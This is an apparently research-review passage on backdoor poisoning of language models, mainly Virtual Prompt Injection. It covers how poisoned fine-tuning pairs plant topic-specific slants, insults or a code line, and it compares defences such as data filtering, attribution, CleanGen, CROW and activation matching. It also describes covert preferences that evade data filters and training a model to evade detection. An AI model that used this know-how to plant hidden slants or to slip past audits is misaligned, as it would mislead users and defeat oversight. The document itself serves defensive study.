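In the sentiment steering test that scored 13.79%, the planted output was an insult rather than an opinion of OpenAI, so the score doesn't show that virtual prompts are poor at changing a model's tone. The same phrase worked almost perfectly for refusals, so the low score is hard to explain by a failure to recognise the phrase. Other models scored much higher with the same phrase and insult, including 39.0% for Llama 3 8B and 72.7% for Mistral 7B. The benchmark gives a single figure for each setting, so some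 of this spread may come from differences between training runs.

These scores do support the narrower claim that fine-tuning with LoRA on a few hundred poisoned examples can link an inserted phrase to a refusal, an insult or compliance with harmful requests. The success rate varies by phrase, output and model. The benchmark reports no test in which the poisoned models were asked about OpenAI without the phrase, which would have shown whether they had also learned something about the topic. The same limit applies to its results on removing "VPI" backdoors.

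*ELBA-Bench* uses the name "VPI" differently. Liu and colleagues score VPI largely on classification tasks, such as labelling tweets as hateful or normal, where success means that the model outputs the planted label. In their formal definition, the attacker inserts a trigger into the input. On Llama 2 7B, their VPI succeeded every time on tweets but only 14.75% of the time on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM*, which also uses inserted triggers, reports 81.82% for "VPI" on the same model with requests from the same set.

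By contrast, Das and colleagues and the May 2026 survey use real topics as triggers, so their results concern virtual prompts. A reader has to look at the test inputs to tell which attack a "VPI" score measures. If the inputs are unrelated instructions with a phrase attached, the score measures a fixed-phrase backdoor.

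## Screening the training data

A developer who trains on other people's data may be able to remove the poisoned examples before training. The teacher model wrote those answers to requests that included the virtual prompt, which the attacker then deleted from the dataset. The answers therefore fit the visible questions less well than ordinary answers would.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, print one of the question-and-answer pairs from the original VPI study. The question is a request for two diplomatic initiatives that Joe Biden has proposed. The answer names two, then adds an unrequested comment that critics think they may be more about appearances than change.

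The mismatch between question and answer that a filter looks for also teaches the model the instruction, so an attacker who makes the answers fit their questions better weakens the effect of each pair. But training adds up small differences over hundreds of pairs, while a filter that rates pairs one at a time has to detect the difference in a single answer.

### Removing low-rated pairs

Yan and colleagues tested a filter that Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) designed in *AlpaGasus* to improve training rather than to stop attacks. ChatGPT rates the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5, and the developer keeps only the examples that score at least 4.5. The filter keeps 9,229 of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca's original training data and discards the other 82%.

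Filtering the training data harms Alpaca surprisingly little. Three people compared answers to 160 prompts from two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained on the filtered data and one on the full data. They preferred the filtered model's answer 63 times and the full model's 33 times, with 64 ties. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter filtered model did slightly worse than the full one, scoring 38.8% compared with 40.9%.

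Yan and colleagues applied the same filter to seven poisoned datasets, each with 520 poisoned examples. Multiplying the size of each filtered dataset by its poisoning rate gives the number of poisoned examples left. The table also gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 10, of the teacher's answers to test questions when the teacher had the virtual prompt in its input.

| Planted behaviour | Quality of the teacher's steered answers | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
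|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on OpenAI | 4.7 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Planted line in Python code | not rated | 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive on OpenAI | 6.0 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative on Joe Biden | 5.7 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative on abortion | 6.7 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive on abortion | 6.9 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive on Joe Biden | 7.2 | 106 | 1.14% |

For the four behaviours at the top of the table, models trained on the filtered data behaved much like clean ones. For the other three, the filter weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

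The last row looks odd, because the filter removed four fifths of the poisoned examples and the poisoning rate still went up. Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate before filtering, $s_p$ the share of poisoned examples that pass, and $s_c$ the share of ordinary examples that pass. The new rate is

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\, s_p}{\rho\, s_p + (1-\rho)\, s_c}$$

which is lower than $\rho$ only if $s_p$ is smaller than $s_c$. About 17.8% of the ordinary examples passed in every run, compared with 20.4% of the flattering answers about Biden. ChatGPT rated those answers slightly better than Alpaca's usual ones.

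Deleting the same share of the data at random would have left about 92 poisoned examples. Compared with that, the filter did very well against the code attack and both slants on OpenAI, modestly against the slants on abortion, and worse than random deletion against praise for Biden. The table therefore supports only in part Yan and colleagues' summary that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate.

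The number of examples left after filtering seems to matter more than their share of the data. The 14 remaining negative examples about Biden made up 0.15% of the filtered data and had little effect, whereas 52 examples, or 0.1% of the full dataset, had made 40% of answers negative. The comparison is imperfect because the 14 that passed the filter were probably among the mildest.

A developer also can't tell from the filter's results that an attack took place. In the run with negative answers about Biden, the filter discarded 42,832 examples, and only 506 of them (1.2%) were poisoned. The rest were clean examples that ChatGPT had scored low for other reasons. The filter rejected coding examples more often than those on most other subjects, and only 85 of the 718 in the original Alpaca data passed.

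Much of the filter's success may come from its strictness. ChatGPT gave scores in half-point steps, and lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0 would keep about 39,000 examples instead of 9,229. So around 30,000 examples scored exactly 4.0 and were removed for falling half a point short. Yan and colleagues don't report how many poisoned pairs would pass at 4.0. A developer with better data than Alpaca's would lose more good examples to the strict threshold and might well choose the looser one.

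### Why praise gets through

The better GPT-4 rated the teacher's steered answers, the more of the poisoned examples passed the filter, with one small exception. GPT-4 is a different judge from the one used in the filter and rated answers to different questions, so the agreement suggests that the filter mostly measures how much the hidden instruction damaged the answers.

On Biden, the positive instruction lowered the teacher's average quality from 7.8 to 7.2, a much smaller drop than the negative instruction caused. Most of the teacher's answers about Biden were already positive, so asking for a slightly warmer tone changed them little. Model judges may also prefer praise. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of model-based evaluation, lists a bias towards cheerful or neutral answers over negative ones.

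Tone can't be the whole explanation, because the filter caught nearly all of the flattering answers about OpenAI. The teacher was already even more positive about OpenAI than about Biden, yet the instruction to be positive lowered the quality of its answers from 7.1 to 6.0. Yan and colleagues don't say why. Perhaps the teacher knew less about the company and padded its answers with vague or false praise, which a judge of accuracy would mark down. On abortion, where many of the questions have no single accurate answer, answers slanted in either direction often passed.

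The failure to filter out the abortion attack is more worrying than the failure on Biden, because the abortion attack had a large effect before filtering and 83 of its examples remained afterward. The positive attack on Biden had little room to change the model.

Having the judge rate balance as well as accuracy might catch more of the slanted answers. But the judge would need a reliable standard of balance for every topic, and its own biases would then shape the training data.

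### Adding honest examples

A developer can also leave the poisoned pairs in place and add a larger number of clean examples on the same subject. In Yan and colleagues' tests, this cut negative answers about Biden by more than two thirds and nearly eliminated the planted line of code.

This is practical for code, since a few popular programming languages cover most requests. It is much harder for opinions. The approximate rule from the dilution results, in which the slant shrinks in proportion to the steered share of on-topic examples, gives the number of honest examples needed to bring the rate down from $q$ to $r$:

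$$n_c = n_p\left(\frac{q}{r} - 1\right)$$

With 260 steered examples and $q$ at 44.5%, getting down to 5% would take about 2,050 honest examples. Protecting a hundred topics this way would take about 205,000, four times the size of Alpaca's dataset. These figures extrapolate from one topic, and a real developer wouldn't know $n_p$. The attacker could also choose a topic outside the hundred, such as a local politician or a small company.

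Filtering can reduce dilution by removing honest examples along with the poisoned ones. Alpaca's data contains seven honest examples that mention Biden, and if they pass the filter at the average rate, only one will be left. The 14 surviving negative examples would then make up nearly all of the model's training on Biden, as the 520 did before filtering.

### Looking for patterns across examples

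Comparing training examples with each other can reveal patterns that don't show in any single example. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a small reference model answer each input and flag the training answers that share few word sequences with its output. They then group the flagged answers by vocabulary. The poisoned answers form a tight group because they all contain the same planted sentence, for example "Get out of my way!", while the clean answers are scattered.

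On two Chinese–English translation datasets, the method caught 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms, and the backdoors no longer worked after training. The triggers included rare words, combinations of words and a sentence structure, but the type of trigger made no difference because the method examines the answers.

It would probably do worse on a virtual prompt that slants opinions. The critical remarks vary from answer to answer, and two honest answers to an open-ended question may also share few phrases. But the planted answers share a subject. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a simple count of names would show Biden in about 520 examples instead of seven. The count wouldn't show whether the examples are slanted, but a reviewer could use it to choose which ones to read together. With 26 examples, the excess would be much easier to miss.

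### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Data attribution starts with something the model does and estimates which training examples caused it. The estimate usually relies on the same product of gradients that helps explain how a slant can spread between topics.

Panda and colleagues tried this on VPI. They added 50 of Yan and colleagues' negative examples about Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the combined set. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on ten two-choice questions about each topic.

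An older method, LESS, averages the similarity of the gradients over the training run. This average can hide an example that matters a lot at a few points and hardly at all otherwise. f-INE instead collects the similarities at 100 points in training, both for batches that include the example and for batches that don't, and measures how easily a statistical test can tell the two sets apart.

One poisoned example pairs a request for a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood with a story that ends by hinting that his talk of unity may be nostalgia. LESS scored it 0.04, while f-INE scored it 2.64, which put it in the top tenth of the ranking. A rating for accuracy might easily miss a pair like this, since a story doesn't have to be accurate.

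Overall, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% for a random order. This is progress, but the ranking is still a poor basis for deletion. The top fifth is a little over 200 examples, so a developer who deleted it would lose well over 100 clean examples and leave up to 20 poisoned ones in place. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, 26 poisoned examples were enough to make a quarter of the answers negative.

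The ranking also depends on questions about Biden, so someone has to suspect that topic first. This makes attribution more useful for investigating a slant that users have noticed than for screening a new dataset. The results still need checking. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates these methods on pretraining data, reports that the top-ranked examples are relevant on average but don't always have the property in question.

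### What a reader of the data can miss

Another option, which is cheap, is to have an AI system read the dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether customers' fine-tuning jobs were malicious. They tested it on five benign jobs and eight attacks whose training examples look harmless individually. When the auditor could only look up individual training examples, it caught 23.1% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

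Part of the problem was how much of the data the auditor could cover. An auditor that could read examples and question the models caught 20.3%, and it caught 43.7% when other models summarised the whole dataset for it. None of the eight attacks planted a slant on a topic, so the rates for a virtual prompt could be quite different. But one attack hid its harmful examples in 1% of the data, the same share as in the main VPI experiments, and it was especially hard for the auditor to detect from the data alone.

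All of these checks assume that the planted behaviour is visible somewhere in the data, which isn't always true. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a covert liking for a chosen person, country or religion. None of eleven data-level defences reliably removed it. Their main filters caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although such filters caught every example of an ordinary backdoor. The same problem affects pretraining data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made language models learn secret responses to secret prompts when neither appeared in the training text.

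Attribution could in principle help here, because it doesn't depend on what the text says. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that pick up a preference for an animal from lists of numbers. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on the top-ranked 30% of the lists produced the full effect, and training only on the lowest-ranked lists removed it. The ranking separated the lists less well for elephants, and with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model it hardly worked except for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether the ranking would work.

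*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that such preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. It suggests recording where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it. Only the record of origin is likely to help with a virtual prompt. The teacher in the VPI experiments was an ordinary OpenAI model that was almost never negative about Biden unless asked to be, so testing it would have revealed nothing.

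## Detecting and removing the behaviour in a trained model

Most methods for finding a backdoor in a trained model look for a fixed string that triggers the behaviour or a fixed text that the model then produces. Haselhorst and colleagues list methods that reconstruct the trigger, filters that delete out-of-place words from the input, and detectors trained on labelled examples of the behaviour. These methods are poorly suited to a virtual prompt with a semantic trigger. A question about Joe Biden, for example, contains no trigger string to recover, and the critical remarks differ from answer to answer, so there is no fixed wording to search for.

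How well a filter works depends on the kind of trigger. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested one that deletes unexpected words from film reviews before a poisoned Llama 2 7B labels them. The filter cut the attack success rate from 99.1% to 40.7% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 100% to 96.3% when it was an unusual sentence structure. Translating the reviews into Chinese and back lowered the rate for the sentence-structure trigger to 33.8%. Translation doesn't remove a trigger that is a topic, however, because a question about Biden's health plan is still about Biden afterwards.

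### Adding text to the input

People who use a model through a company's website can change only what they type, so their simplest defence is to ask the model to avoid bias. Yan and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca. With the gpt-3.5-turbo model they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it cut the rate of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. The clean model's rate was 0.5%, so the request removed about 60% of the planted effect.

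The difference is probably due to Alpaca's poor instruction-following, which also made the attacker's prompt less effective when it was written into the input. Today's models follow instructions far better, so a request for balance might be more effective on them. But they might also learn the slant more thoroughly, and the 2023 results don't show which effect would be larger.

Another option is to show the model examples of normal answers, which Mo and colleagues call defensive demonstrations. They used VPI to make Llama 2 7B negative about Biden or OpenAI. A clean copy of the model then answered questions about related topics, such as Donald Trump and DeepMind. Before each test question, the researchers inserted one or five of these question-answer pairs, chosen at random or for their similarity to the test question. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

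| Model and demonstrations | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, none | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Poisoned model, none | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Poisoned model, one random | 40.9 | 56.6 |
| Poisoned model, five random | 38.2 | 55.3 |
| Poisoned model, one similar | 40.5 | 71.5 |
| Poisoned model, five similar | 35.5 | 64.1 |

The best setting removed only 28% of the planted effect for Biden and 34% for OpenAI, though Mo and colleagues call the reduction satisfactory. The method did far better on classification. In one test, where the examples also explained the reason for each label, a backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0.2%. Classification examples show the model how to do the task correctly, whereas a fair essay about DeepMind gives it little information about what a fair essay on OpenAI would contain.

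Some of the demonstrations may also have been poor examples of fairness. In the Biden test, the clean model answered 75.5% of the questions on the neighbouring topic negatively, so the poisoned model's prompt probably often contained a critical answer about a politician just before the question about Biden. In the OpenAI test, only 5.7% of the answers on the neighbouring topic were negative, and the demonstrations helped somewhat more.

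Mo and colleagues also had a model check and correct its own answers. This reduced the success rate of a rare-word backdoor in Llama 3 8B from 99.7% to 23.4% on film reviews. They did not test the method against VPI. A model reviewing its answer about Biden is still discussing Biden, so the virtual prompt could affect the review too.

### Replacing suspicious words in the output

Someone who runs the model themselves can compare its output with that of a second model. CleanGen does this while the model is writing. The suspect model proposes a few tokens, and a trusted reference model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them. The software then divides one probability by the other:

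$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If this score reaches a threshold, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there. In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues set the threshold at 20 and checked four tokens at a time.

This should work very well on the planted line of code. If the poisoned model writes `print("pwned!")` with probability 0.6 and a clean one writes it with probability one in a million, the score is 600,000. A slant is harder to catch. In the earlier two-word example, the instruction raised the probability of "vague" from 0.1 to 0.6, which gives a score of only 6.

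Even so, CleanGen removed almost all of the slant when Das and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B. On their scale from 0 to 1, VPI had raised the model's mean negativity from 0.13 to 0.37, and CleanGen lowered it to 0.14. With CleanGen, mean negativity was between 0.11 and 0.15 for every topic and poisoning rate, including in models trained only on steered answers. The score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 0.46.

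Das and colleagues credit the second model for this success but don't examine which tokens it replaced. Perhaps a slanted answer depends on a few key words. For example, a balanced model might rarely begin a sentence with "Critics" after describing a health plan, and once CleanGen replaces that word, the rest of the sentence changes too. GPT-4 wrote the planted answers, so some of their phrasing may also have been unusual for Llama 2.

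The test was a best case, because the reference was the original Llama 2 7B, the model the attacker had started from. A user with a trustworthy copy of that model could use it alone, which would take less memory than running both. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has a skill that the reference lacks. But the reference may also give a low probability to the words that express this skill, and CleanGen could then remove them along with the slant. The MMLU score can't show this problem, because the poisoned model had no new skill to lose.

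### Retraining the weights

CROW needs no second model, because it changes the suspect model's own weights. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. CROW's inventors observed that these updates are fairly smooth for clean inputs and more erratic when a trigger is present. If $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ and there are $N$ layers, one can measure the unevenness as

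$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\big(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l-1})\big)$$

The defender starts with a small set of ordinary questions and answers. For each one, the software shifts the numbers that represent the input in the direction that makes the hidden states more uneven, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then fine-tunes the model to keep the updates smooth despite this disturbance, while still predicting the answer:

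$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second.

There is reason to doubt that this would work on a virtual prompt. A question about Biden is an ordinary input and a critical paragraph is ordinary prose, so the hidden states may not be erratic. Das and colleagues tested CROW on the same models as CleanGen. The table gives averages over three topics and four poisoning rates. "Joined answers" are training answers that contain both a normal response and a steered one.

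| Attack | Negativity, no defence | Negativity, CleanGen | Negativity, CROW | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| VPI, joined answers | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Composite trigger (fixed phrase) | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX (fixed phrase) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

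CROW barely changed the average slant from VPI and reduced the model's general ability. Das and colleagues conclude that both defences can mitigate these backdoors, but only CleanGen did so for VPI.

Results also differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. With joined answers and a poisoning rate of 5%, CROW cut negativity on abortion from 0.52 to 0.15. When the training data contained only steered answers, CROW raised negativity on Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. Das and colleagues suggest that a higher poisoning rate embeds the behaviour more firmly. That could explain why CROW failed to remove the behaviour, but not why the behaviour grew stronger.

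The semantic trigger can't be the whole reason for the failure, because CROW removed slants that ordinary fine-tuning had introduced on the same topics. The clearest case is a model trained only on steered answers about OpenAI. CROW reduced its negativity from 0.58 to 0.10, but its MMLU score also fell, from 0.42 to 0.30, where guessing would give 0.25. CROW may therefore have removed the slant partly by damaging the model. Das and colleagues don't report results for a clean model after CROW, which would show how much damage the method causes by itself.

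### Why success against refusals is a poor guide

BackdoorLLM tested more defences than Das and colleagues did, but on a different problem. The planted behaviours were refusing a request and complying with a harmful one, and it did not test any defence against sentiment steering. All the triggers were fixed phrases, including the one labelled VPI. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B, in percent, averaged over five kinds of trigger.

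| Defence | Refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 96.1 (probably 84.2) |
| Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples | 38.0 | 83.8 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Removing half of the weights | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Changing how randomly the model picks words | 18.1 | 83.6 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 85.6 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 42.2 |

The 96.1% for harmful requests without a defence is doubtful. The five figures behind it match, to two decimal places, the benchmark's results for a different attack, which makes the model mislabel film reviews. The benchmark's own results for harmful requests average 84.2%. This lower figure fits better with Li and colleagues' statement that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes made the attack more successful. The published figures contradict that statement, because they show a lower success rate with either defence than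 with none for every trigger.

From a baseline of 84.2%, CleanGen halved compliance, while the other defences barely reduced it. All of them appear to reduce it by at least ten percentage points if the published figure is used as the baseline instead.

Some of the methods that reduced refusals also make the model's output worse in general. Removing half of the weights raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 7.7 to 11.9. Random word choice worked best at a temperature of 3.0, which would make most answers barely coherent.

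Li and colleagues suggest that refusals are easier to remove because the planted output is always the same, while a harmful request can have many different answers. Slanted answers about Biden are more like the answers to harmful requests, so CROW's 4.7% on refusals is little evidence of how well it would work against virtual prompts. Variety in the output doesn't fully explain which behaviours are hard to remove, because CleanGen left 42.2% of the harmful compliance but almost none of the slant in the tests by Das and colleagues.

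### Finding the topic by comparing activations

Even a perfect removal method doesn't show whether the model had the behaviour in the first place. An auditor who suspects a slant but doesn't know the topic could ask the model about thousands of people, companies and causes and read all the answers. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues propose, narrows the search without generating any answers.

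The auditor needs the suspect model and a second, public model that is presumably clean. The first step is to run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce them. If $h_l^{S}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the other model's, training minimises

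$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{S}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

over the set of prompts $X$. The result is a copy that imitates the suspect on ordinary text. Because the prompts contain few or no triggers, the copy has no chance to learn the planted behaviour. When the auditor later runs new prompts through both models, their activations should differ most where the suspect does something that the ordinary prompts didn't reveal.

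Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of these to cover everyday requests, without knowing that any model had a backdoor. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its difference exceeds the average for ordinary prompts:

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The Harry Potter model quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, although they don't trigger the quotations. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise also stood out, though the paper gives their score as 2.74 in one place and 5.01 in another. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could work out roughly what to test next.

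The tests of this method are the most relevant because they used semantic triggers and outputs with no fixed wording. The table shows z-scores for new prompts that meet the trigger condition and for near misses, which are similar prompts that should get a normal answer.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | z, trigger | z, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | One of 30 fixed quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 |
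| Racist messages | Sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | Romantic replies | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee who asks about policy | Support for redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last row is the closest to a virtual prompt, since the model gives a political slant to answers that otherwise vary freely. Its signal is much weaker than that of the fixed quotations but still clear. The highest-scoring groups included questions about social policy and claims to hold a federal job, which are the two halves of the trigger.

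A real auditor wouldn't have the prompts behind the trigger column and would have to rely on neighbouring topics in the pool. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts on neighbouring topics by hand, which makes the test somewhat easier than an audit of an unknown model. A high rank proves little by itself, because about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% in any model, including a clean one.

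The method could miss a slant on a popular topic if the ordinary prompts include it, because the copy would then learn the slant too. This may not matter much for Biden, since 10,000 prompts would mention him only once or twice if he came up as rarely as he does in Alpaca's data. A planted behaviour that affects Python code would be harder to find, because many ordinary prompts ask for code.

Results on commercial models were weaker. The researchers looked for signs of political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Prompts on topics sensitive in China had a z-score of 5.0 for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek. The same comparison with Llama 2 showed no increase on these topics, so Qwen's result isn't just a general effect of instruction tuning. But the result can't show that anyone planted the behaviour deliberately, and the same would be true if the test found a slant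 about Biden.

Training a model to evade the test damaged the backdoor. In all six attempts, the Harry Potter model reacted to fewer than half of the messages that should have triggered it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on just one backdoor, so they only hypothesise that other backdoors may be equally hard to hide.

They compare their method with a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which also needs no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. For a virtual prompt, this could reveal suspicious questions and answers about the same person. But the scanner depends on how much the model has memorised, and the Harry Potter model showed only weak signs of memorising its training examples.

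### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

If backdoors share parts of the same internal machinery, a defender might be able to damage an unknown one by planting and then removing another. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether backdoors overlap in this way. For a trigger $t$, they averaged the change it causes in the activations at each layer:

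$$\Delta_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big)$$

Researchers compared backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some used an inserted string as the trigger, and others used a writing style or a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the changes from different backdoors had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 even when their triggers were of different kinds, and 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same kind.

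The defence has two training stages. The defender first adds a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger word, each paired with a harmful answer. The training data also includes harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse requests that contain the word. This removes the dummy backdoor and, if the two backdoors overlap enough, the unknown one too. The table gives success rates in percent for the unknown backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B.

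| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 2.0 |

Fine-tuning on refusals alone had a much smaller effect, so extra safety training doesn't fully explain the result. With the defence, the model's general helpfulness score rose slightly. In the same tests on Mistral 7B, the defence worked equally well but lowered the helpfulness score from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

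Iwahana and colleagues did not test topics as triggers. A Shakespearean style is closer to a topic than an inserted string is, because it runs through the whole input, but it doesn't depend on the input's subject. Their measure of overlap also requires the same request with and without the trigger, which is impossible when the trigger is the subject of the request.

The outputs included open-ended answers to harmful requests, but not slanted answers. Despite its name, the "NegSentiment" experiment planted a fixed insult at the start of the answer, "You are stupid", the same one as in BackdoorLLM. The defence cut the rate of this insult from 96–100% to at most 3%. The dummy backdoor produced the same insult, so its overlap with the planted backdoor was about as large as it could be.

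The defender must also know what sort of behaviour to remove. Planting a dummy backdoor that inserted the insult did not reliably remove a backdoor that caused harmful compliance. To remove a virtual prompt, a defender might have to plant a dummy slant of the right kind, such as negativity, without knowing which topic the attacker targeted. That may be feasible, since there are fewer kinds of slant than possible topics, but it remains untested.

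Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one behaviour sometimes carries over to others. They used six models from three families and eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, changed the text to capitals or lower case, made it describe something positive or negative, or inserted the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

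One backdoor was removed by training the model on ordinary web text that contained the backdoor's three trigger words but continued normally. This taught the model to ignore the words. The other seven triggers were then tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without any triggers left the backdoors working, so the model hadn't just forgotten them through further training.

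The fixed sentences were the exception, surviving the removal of other kinds of backdoor almost unchanged, although fixed outputs were the easiest to remove in BackdoorLLM. The two results are compatible because BackdoorLLM's defences acted on the whole model or its output, while the effect of removing one backdoor on another depends on how much the two have in common.

Bouger and colleagues measured this with a distance between the changes that two removals make. If $\bar d_i^{(l)}$ is the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $l$ of the model, the distance is

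$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_l \big|\bar d_i^{(l)} - \bar d_j^{(l)}\big|$$

They computed both changes on text containing the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to suppress. The distance between the changes is small when removing one backdoor alters the same components, by similar amounts, as removing the other. In that case, they report, removing one also suppresses the other. A defender can't use this distance to predict success against an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger and a model from which someone has already removed the backdoor.

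Unlike the dummy backdoor experiments, these tests included outputs with a positive or negative slant and no fixed wording. But the slant was general rather than about a particular subject, and none of the eight triggers was semantic. All were strings of unusual words in the middle of ordinary text, so the effect may have carried over partly because the model learned to ignore such strings. That would not help with a question about Biden, which contains no such string.
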